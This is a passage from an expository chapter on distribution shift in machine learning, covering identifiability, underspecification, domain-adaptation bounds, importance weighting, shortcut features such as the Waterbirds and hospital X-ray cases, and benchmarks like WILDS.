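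Suppose a function is defined on all real numbers, but all the training data lie between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Adding a second function that is zero on that interval and takes any values outside it doesn't change the answer on any training example, or on any held-out example from the same interval. No score computed on the interval can therefore distinguish the sum from the original function. Statisticians say that the data don't identify the function outside the interval.

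*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to functions that agree only approximately. Its main example is $\sin x$ and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which differ by at most about 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Suppose two functions differ by $\epsilon$ (root mean square) on the training region, and $n$ labels contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any method of choosing between the functions from these data then has, for at least one of them, a probability of choosing correctly of no more than

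$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. The limit covers held-out loss and cross-validation. With 4 million examples it rises to 84%, so more data eventually help if the functions differ at all on the training region. If they agree there exactly, the limit stays at 50%.

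A model's predictions outside the training region therefore depend on its assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues divide these into assumptions about the features, the transformation of the labels and the model class. For example, $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are close between 1 and 2, but at 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Linear regression on the logarithms of both the input and the label assumes a power law. When trained on noisy data from $x^2$ between 1 and 2, it had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. Taking the logarithm of only the label assumes exponential growth, and this gave an error of over 9,999%.

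### Changing the features and the model class

In most of their experiments, Aguilar and colleagues kept the training data the same and varied these assumptions. The table gives errors outside the training range, as a percentage of the average size of the true value. Inside the range, none of these models had an error above about 7%.

| Task | Network, raw inputs | Network, suitable features | Linear regression, suitable features |
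|---|---|---|---|
| Sine function | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Chemical reaction rates | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods of planets | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

For the sine function, the suitable features are $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. They give $x = 1 + 2\pi$ the same values as $x = 1$, so every input outside the training range looks like one inside it. Using these features also cut the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, from 226.2% to 0.1% with no change in its weights. But these features assume that the function repeats. If the true function were the Taylor polynomial, the same predictions would have an error of 99.8%.

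The planet example shows that the choice of model class also matters. The models were trained on 1,881 planets close to their stars and tested on predicting the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the planet's distance and the star's mass. Linear regression extends this linear relationship beyond the training data, but a neural network may not, and the network's error was 60.9% even with the logarithms as inputs.

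A wrong assumption can even give a lower held-out error than the right one. In another experiment with periodic functions, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an average error of 0.004 inside the training range, compared with 0.008 for features with the exact frequency. Outside that range, their error was about 30 times as high.

The sine experiment illustrates the argument only indirectly. Its labels contain no noise, so the data rule out the Taylor polynomial, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their probability limit is uninformative for several of their experiments. The network's failure shows only that training didn't find the right continuation. In a related test, they used cross-validation to choose among periodic, polynomial and raw features for data from a sine function. It selected the periodic features in about 81% of 300 trials. Scoring the candidates on examples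 from just outside the training range selected the periodic features every time, but this requires labelled examples from that region.

Aguilar and colleagues also tested images of lymph-node tissue. A network trained on images from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 on images from those hospitals but 0.754 on images from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. Converting all images to a common staining colour raised the AUC at the other hospital to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image did as well, at 0.987, so an assumption can help without modelling the dyes in detail. In a DNA experiment, building in knowledge of the genetic code improved results on five new organisms. This result is harder to interpret because the AUC on the training organism also rose, from 0.745 to 0.962, so the gain wasn't specific to new distributions.

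### Equal held-out scores, different behaviour

Even with the same data, features and model class, training may return any of several functions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out error. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other distributions.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an infectious period of $D$ days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a 10-day infectious period and a rate of 0.7 with a 2-day period both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 4.5% with the second.

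To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across networks of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on such corrupted images.

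They found similar variation in other applications:

- Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of them assigned similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types but not on the new one.
- One hundred versions of the language model BERT resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. The correlation between their associations of gender with professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
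- Fifteen models for predicting kidney injury had similar held-out scores but depended to different degrees on the time of day and the choice of blood tests. Changing these details in the records flipped decisions for mostly different patients in the two models compared.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures like the one with the ink marks. In that case, the best predictor on the training distribution has to use the marks, so every well-trained network should fail in much the same way. When a problem is underspecified, a better-behaved model can have an equally good held-out score, and adding a suitable constraint may produce that model without lowering the score. This is supported by a preliminary experiment on kidney injury, in which a model trained without time stamps did equally well on held-out data.

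But the random seed explains only a small part of the fall on pixelated images. The average fell by 56 points, while the standard deviation between networks was 2.4, so most of the fall was common to all 50. Underspecification could still play a larger role, because the networks shared an architecture and a training method that may have led them all to similar solutions. D'Amour and colleagues also note that varying only the seed underestimates the range of models with equal held-out error.

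Separate training runs can also produce models that follow different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies transformers that classify strings of brackets. The models could reach perfect accuracy on the training distribution either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match or by checking that the brackets nest properly. The string ")(" passes the first test but fails the second. On new kinds of strings, separately trained models clustered around different rules.

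Larger language models may vary less across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models trained with different seeds and found that the predictions of larger models grew closer again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was less reliable on rare words. The study's average over words doesn't show how similarly the models would behave on unusual inputs, where disagreement matters most.

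### Real shifts are not arbitrary

Under the identifiability argument, a function can do anything outside the training region, but real new distributions are usually related to the training distribution. On the rebuilt ImageNet, for example, the models kept almost the same ranking as on the original, which arbitrary changes would not produce. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how badly a network will do on a particular new distribution.

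Aguilar and colleagues reply that their limit applies to any two smooth, plausible candidates that nearly agree on the training region, so it doesn't require arbitrary functions. This is a good answer where two such candidates exist, as with the power law and the exponential. But assuming smoothness and a modest shift can still rule out large errors near the training data. The objection succeeds to the extent that we can justify those assumptions, and we can't justify them with held-out data from the training distribution.

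Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, make the necessary assumption explicit. For every classifier $h$ in a class $H$ with two labels, they prove that

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The divergence $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in how often any two classifiers in $H$ disagree. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $H$ with the lowest total error on the two distributions. That total is $\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$.

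The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. On $Q$, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most $\frac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$ higher on $Q$ than on $P$, where it is at most the sum of their errors.

Each term requires different evidence:

- **Error on the training distribution**, $R_P(h)$, requires labelled examples from $P$.
- **Divergence** requires only unlabelled examples from both distributions. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, because the divergence is small if no classifier of the right kind can do so.
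- **Joint error**, $\lambda$, requires labelled examples from $Q$, or an assumption that some classifier in $H$ does well on both distributions.

Concept shift shows why the bound needs $\lambda$. If the inputs stay the same but every label reverses, the divergence is zero, yet any classifier that is right on $P$ is wrong on $Q$. The two errors always add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the bound guarantees nothing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no classifier does well on both distributions.

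Noisy labels also raise $\lambda$. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) criticises existing theories for assuming that each input has one fixed label. Ben-David and colleagues do allow for noisy labels, but if 10% of labels are wrong at random on both distributions, $\lambda$ is at least 0.2.

The identifiability problem also affects the divergence term. If half of the inputs in use never occur in training, and $H$ contains two networks that agree on all training inputs but disagree on all the new ones, then half of the divergence is at least 0.5. Estimating the divergence from samples also requires a margin for error that grows with the VC dimension. For a dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples from each distribution, the margin in the theorem is 68 percentage points. For large networks, the bound is useful mainly as an account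 of what has to be true, and it can't certify an error rate.

### Importance weighting

If the training data include every kind of input that matters but in the wrong proportions, developers can reweight them. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by how much more probable the example is under $Q$ than under $P$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(x_i,y_i)}{P(x_i,y_i)}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

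For a fixed $f$, this is an unbiased estimate of $R_Q(f)$, as Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. The probability $P$ of drawing an example cancels the $P$ in the denominator. Under covariate shift, the weight reduces to $Q(x)/P(x)$, which developers can estimate without labels from $Q$. Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered covariate shift, among other assumptions, in 2016.

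Suppose 990 of 1,000 training images show daytime scenes and 10 show night-time ones, while use is split evenly. Each daytime image gets a weight of $0.5/0.99$, or about 0.5, and each night-time image a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{990 \times 0.505^2 + 10 \times 50^2} \approx 40$$

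The ten night-time images carry half the total weight, so one more mistake among them raises the estimated error by 5 percentage points. If losses vary about equally by day and night, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 40 images.

Weighting the training examples may also have little effect on a network large enough to fit them all. Once the loss on each example is almost zero, the weighted total is almost zero whatever the weights. Weighting can still matter if training stops early or includes a penalty on large parameters.

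The method fails completely if the training set contains no night-time images. The weight for night would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no image to apply it to. Two networks that agree on the daytime images would get the same score under any finite weights, however much they differ at night. Choosing between them requires night-time images or an assumption that connects night to day. Without either, the network's behaviour at night depends on which of the agreeing functions training happens to produce.

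## Shortcut features that predict in training and fail elsewhere

When several functions fit the training data, training often finds one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the shift of interest. For example, hospital A sends its sickest patients to one X-ray machine, so a network can predict illness by recognizing the machine. This pattern holds across the training distribution, unlike the link between pacemakers and healthy lungs, which arose by chance. The shortcut therefore also works on held-out images from hospital A, and more data from that hospital make it look more reliable.

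Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how the new data differ from the training data. A lake in the background is good evidence that a bird is a waterbird as long as people photograph birds in their usual habitats, but it becomes a shortcut when the birds appear elsewhere.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to study this problem. They pasted birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another, usually waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

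They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these images until it classified every one correctly. It was right on 97.3% of test images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, but on only 60.0% of images in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. These errors barely lower the average because mismatched images are rare. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers average accuracy by only about half a point.

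### An X-ray network and the hospital behind the image

The shortcut in the best-documented medical case was unintentional. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

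Pneumonia was so much more common in Mount Sinai's images than in the NIH's that the hospital alone predicted it well. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images and 20% of their images without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, which means that much of the pooled score came from ranking images from one hospital above those from the other. The images contain enough information about their origin that a separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH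 images.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the drop in performance, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on held-out images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network's AUC on the held-out images rose, but its AUC in Indiana was significantly lower than on those images. This is strong evidence that the network used a shortcut, because the training sets differed only in how strongly pneumonia was correlated with the hospital. The size of the drop is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia.

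A cruder shortcut, the patient's age, may have affected early studies of COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most of these studies took their X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged 1 to 5. A network could then separate many of the images by age.

### Why training ends up with shortcuts

A shortcut can lower the expected error on the training distribution. Suppose blurred photographs let a network identify the bird itself correctly only 90% of the time, while the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. When the two cues disagree, the background is correct about twice as often as the network's identification from the bird itself. The best possible classifier on this distribution therefore follows the background, and it misclassifies every bird that appears against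 the wrong background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off in regression between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss.

This can't be the whole explanation when the real feature is clear enough to predict the label alone. A network may still rely on the shortcut because it learns the shortcut sooner. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. During training, they regularly checked its output on landbirds with a land background, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. Its output for the background settled much faster than for the bird.

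They also derive a condition for this order. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and of the real feature. The network learns the shortcut faster at first if

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the share of images where the shortcut helps minus the share where it misleads. When the background matches in 95% of images, the factor is 0.9, and the shortcut comes first if it is at least 1.12 times as strong as the real feature. When it matches in only 75%, the shortcut has to be more than twice as strong. The proof treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. It also leaves the strengths unknown, so it can't be used to predict which feature of a photograph will come first.

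The 2019 Waterbirds results fit this order. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after a few epochs, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%. Early stopping keeps a network from fitting noise in weak directions, but here it left the network almost entirely dependent on the background.

### The cost of a rule in bits

Learning speed doesn't say when a network will move on from a shortcut as its training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this by treating learning as compression. Suppose two people both have the training images, and one has to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule $p$ for predicting labels, then adds whatever the rule leaves uncertain. For $N$ examples, the expected total is

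$$\text{total}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right]$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the second term is the cross-entropy loss of its predictions, in bits. According to this account, training ends at the rule with the lowest total. A preference for short descriptions helps networks predict well on the training distribution, but here it can cause them to fail on a new one.

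Suppose there are three rules, with made-up bit counts. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule, which uses only features that hold everywhere, takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per example. The third rule also recognises the environment an example comes from, such as the hospital, and uses patterns specific to that environment. It takes 10,000 bits to describe and needs no further bits per example.

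| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule that uses the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 3,600 | **1,180** | **1,180** | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

The lowest total in each row is in bold. The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but needs 0.25 fewer bits per example, so its total is lower after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment rule takes 9,000 more bits to describe than the robust rule but needs 0.05 fewer per example, so its total is the lowest after 9,000/0.05 = 180,000 examples.

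More data therefore helps at first, because the shortcut's frequent mistakes add up until they outweigh the extra length needed to describe a better rule. Later it can hurt, because even a tiny predictive advantage from recognising the environment eventually adds up enough to justify a rule that uses it, and that rule may fail at a new hospital. Held-out error does not reveal the problem, since prediction loss on the training distribution falls with each change of rule, from 0.30 to 0.05 and then to 0.

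The range in which the robust rule needs the fewest bits in total depends on all six numbers. If the shortcut were less reliable and needed 0.55 bits per example, the range would start at 1,800 examples. Pretraining can have a similar effect, because a network that already represents birds well needs fewer bits to describe a rule about them. If the environment were so easy to recognise that the environment rule took less than 1,180 bits to describe, that rule would overtake the shortcut before the robust rule did, and the robust rule would never need the fewest bits. This may be closer to the X-ray case, where a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly.

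### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments, which had opposite links between colour and label. Some images also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels whose pattern came from a list specific to one environment.

In the first set-up, three quarters of the images came from the same environment and had no watermark. The shape of the digit determined the label completely. Colour agreed with the label in 75% of images, so predicting from colour alone leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

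In the second set-up, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be only 85% accurate. A network could do better by memorising 50 watermark patterns for each environment, because the watermark identified the environment, and the environment and colour together determined the label. The networks relied on shape most at an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they largely stopped using shape and used the watermark and colour instead.

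Marty and colleagues used the description length of each rule to predict where the switches would occur. They measured this length by training networks on more and more examples in which only one feature carried information, and adding up the extra loss on new examples until the network had fully learned the feature. A feature that a network learns from few examples has a short description by this measure. Across all their set-ups, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

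That is a close match, and the prediction isn't circular, because each feature's complexity was measured in separate training runs. But "simple" here means "easy for this network to learn", so the account doesn't explain why colour is simpler than shape. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each feature was cleanly separate from the others. Even so, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to another, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Photographs contain many features that overlap and only partly predict the label, and Marty and colleagues leave such data to future work.

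### A proof that the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove for one task that gradient descent learns a shortcut before the real pattern. Each example has $d$ inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither input alone predicts the label. The shortcut is a third input, which equals the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining inputs are random.

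A network with one hidden layer trains on new examples at every step, so overfitting to reused data does not affect the result. Training stops when the same network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, the network then classifies almost all ordinary examples correctly and almost all exceptions wrongly.

The third input is directly correlated with the label, so gradient descent strengthens the shortcut from the beginning. The gradient towards XOR is weak until a neuron already combines the first two inputs in the right way. Both features grow exponentially in the early phase, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

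The shortcut then slows down the learning of XOR. With cross-entropy loss, an example affects the gradient in proportion to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Suppose 10% of examples are exceptions, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever answer the shortcut suggests. The ordinary examples then have a total influence of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the exceptions have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These cancel in the gradient for the shortcut, which stops growing. Both favour XOR, so they add up to 0.18 in its gradient, down from 0.5 at the start of training. If only 0.1% of examples are exceptions, the total is about 0.002 by the time the shortcut stops growing.

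LaBonte and Muthukumar turn this into a waiting time in a simplified model of a single neuron. If its weight for XOR starts at 0.01, XOR overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and about 400 when 0.1% are. (The unit is one divided by the learning rate, in steps.)

The full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 inputs. When exceptions were common enough, the networks eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. Some neurons computed XOR, while others still responded to the third input, which was the shortcut.

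### Larger networks and rare groups

Larger networks usually have a lower average error, but they can do worse on the rare examples where a shortcut fails. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied model size on Waterbirds and on recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with very few blond men. It gave rare groups more weight in the loss, so that the four groups in each task counted equally.

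On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, simple classifiers trained on randomly generated features of the images reached their lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, with 90 features. No classifier large enough to fit the training data got below 42.4%.

A small model can't fit every training image, so with extra weight on rare groups, relying on the shortcut raises its training loss. A large model can use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that memorise fewer examples, which favours a shortcut with few exceptions.

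Sagawa and colleagues illustrated this with 3,000 artificial examples, and the shortcut held for 90% of them. The real features were so noisy that the best rule using them alone gets about 16% of examples wrong. A model that uses the shortcut therefore has 300 exceptions to memorise, whereas one that uses the real features has about 480. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for very large models. When the shortcut held for only half of the examples, relying on it would have left 1,500 exceptions, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Larger models also did better when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise.

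Model size mattered in these results because larger models lost the benefit of giving rare groups extra weight. Without that weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the results don't show that smaller networks are safer in general.

### Failure without a spurious correlation

Networks can also fail because of features that have no correlation with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Contamination* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their model of the data, some features always indicate the class. Background features have the same distribution in both classes, so they are useless for prediction.

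Suppose a neuron raises the network's score for "waterbird" when active, and is active on all 100 waterbirds but only 10 of 100 landbirds. An image affects the neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it. If a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, the waterbirds raise its weight by 50 units in total and the landbirds lower it by 5. So the neuron acquires a large weight on a feature that doesn't predict the class. In a linear network, every neuron is active on every image, so the two effects cancel.

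On the training distribution, the extra weight does little harm. Suppose a waterbird contributes 3 to this neuron's input and −3 to the input of a matching "landbird" neuron, and the background contributes 2 to both. The first neuron outputs 5 and the second outputs 0, so the network classifies the bird correctly. If a new kind of background contributes −2, the first neuron outputs only 1. If it contributes −3 or less, both neurons output 0 and the network can't tell the classes apart. Weight decay doesn't prevent this in the networks that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

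The researchers tested whether a network can become robust by copying a robust one. They used large pretrained models such as CLIP as teachers. CLIP learned from images and captions and performs well under many shifts. A student with the same architecture learned to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of each training image. The researchers then trained one linear classifier on the teacher's representations and another on the student's. Students and teachers had similar accuracy on the training distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and their teachers, and they did worse on two other collections.

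Shortcuts may still explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues rule them out because any shortcut in the teacher's representation should affect the student equally, but the student may find its own shortcut for reproducing that representation, such as inferring part of it from the background. The student also learned from far fewer images than the teacher, and two functions that agree on those images can differ on others. The experiment shows that a good representation on the training images isn't enough, but it doesn't show that feature contamination is the cause.

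The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Mixing backgrounds evenly across the classes removes a shortcut but not feature contamination, which doesn't depend on a correlation between background and class. In the X-ray experiment, equalising the disease rates left no detectable difference between the training hospitals and Indiana, which suggests a shortcut.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

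An ordinary classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can stop learning about the birds once the background predicts the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) proposes instead training a model to generate the images of each class. To classify a new image, the method computes how probable the image is under each class and combines this with how common the class is. Because the model has to account for the whole image, it has to learn about the bird as well as the background.

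They compared this method with standard training on five benchmarks. All networks started from random weights, which helps explain why the standard network did much worse on Waterbirds than the pretrained one from 2019. The table gives accuracy on the training distribution and under a shift, meaning a new distribution, the worst group, or both.

| Benchmark | Standard: training distribution | Generative: training distribution | Standard: under shift | Generative: under shift |
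|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under every shift, and further tests support the explanation. On CivilComments, the gradient from ordinary examples soon vanished in a standard classifier but stayed large in a generative one, which therefore kept learning from them. Training a standard classifier to also predict the text, without knowing its class, did not improve worst-group accuracy (35.4%, versus 35.7% without the extra task). Model size doesn't explain the results either, since larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds.

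Still, the paper's title is an overstatement. A gap remains on every benchmark, and on Waterbirds it is 17 points. On CelebA, a standard network with balanced classes reached 68.9% on the worst group, nearly matching the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost more on the training distribution (nearly 11 points) than it gained on the worst group (8 points). Classifying an image also takes an impractical amount of computation, because the model has to process many noisy copies of it for each class.

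Li and colleagues also found cases where the advantage disappears. They compared simple generative and standard classifiers on artificial data with one real feature, one shortcut and many noise features. When the real feature varied very little within each class, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples. When they made the real feature's standard deviation four times as large, the generative classifier did worse than the standard one on both the training distribution and the rare group. Generative classifiers put more weight on features that vary less within a class, so they avoid relying on a shortcut only if the real feature varies less than the shortcut does.

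## How far accuracy falls on new distributions, and what reduces the fall

Waterbirds contains a shortcut by design, so it can't show how much accuracy a network loses under an ordinary change of hospital, camera or country. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten data sets to measure this. Some test a network on sources absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Others test it on groups that are in its training data, but judge it by the group where it does worst. The table gives results for standard training on seven of the ten.

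| Task | What changes | Measure | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | Place and time | Accuracy, averaged over places | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
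| Toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | Average, then worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | Average, then 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Code completion | Software project | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

(F1 combines the share of a species' photos that the network finds with the share of its identifications that are right.)

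The comparison score has different meanings in different rows, because a network's scores on two distributions can differ for two reasons. The network may lack training on the new distribution, or the new distribution may simply be harder. The wheat networks train on European fields and face North American ones, where the plants may stand closer together and be harder to count. To separate the two effects, write $f$ for the ordinary network and $g$ for one trained on a mixture of both distributions:

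$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_Q(g)}_{\text{lack of training on } Q} + \underbrace{R_Q(g) - R_P(f)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

For wheat and satellite images, Koh and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by training on a different distribution. They tested both networks on the same kind of images, so harder fields don't explain the 13.7 points lost on wheat. For the camera traps, tissue slides and code, they compared one network's scores on the old and new distributions, which doesn't separate that loss from any difference in difficulty between the test sets.

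WILDS shows that real shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but it can't show how often they do, because Koh and colleagues selected data sets with large falls. They left out several real shifts that barely reduced the accuracy of standard models, including some changes of location in driving images and of users in restaurant reviews.

A change that looks large to a person may also leave the data close to what a model was trained on. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested models on chemical elements and crystal symmetries missing from their training data. Many models did well, even fairly simple ones, but most of the "new" materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. On materials outside those regions, the models did poorly, and more training data or longer training helped little or did harm.

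Networks trained on scientific images can lose accuracy on new images even when these come from the same source. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images and in ordinary images of the same tissue after staining. Accuracy fell from 87.6% in training to 76.4% on new patients with infrared images, and from 90.1% to 83.9% with stained ones. This is a generalisation gap, since the new patients came from the same collection, but the cause resembles a shortcut. When the researchers removed all spatial detail and retrained, the infrared networks lost less than half a percentage point of test accuracy, so they had been relying almost entirely on the overall spectrum. The infrared images did contain the information these networks missed, because a second network could convert them into artificial stained images, on which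 a classifier reached 83.2%.

### Old and new accuracy on a line

Models ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test as on the original. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on a new distribution against its held-out accuracy on the old one. They converted both accuracies into standard deviations on a normal curve. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99% or more of the variation for several variants of CIFAR-10, and 98% for the satellite images in WILDS.

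A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that inputs in two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with equal noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\|\theta\|}\right)$$

On the new distribution, the mean shrinks to $\alpha\mu$, the noise grows to $\gamma\sigma$, and the mean also moves in a random direction. With many dimensions, that random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained without knowledge of it, so it hardly affects the classifier's output. Only the other two changes matter, and they affect every classifier alike:

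$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old distribution gets about 87.5% on the new one, and a classifier with 99% accuracy gets about 94.8%. The more accurate classifier has a smaller distribution gap, but it still loses about 4.2 percentage points.

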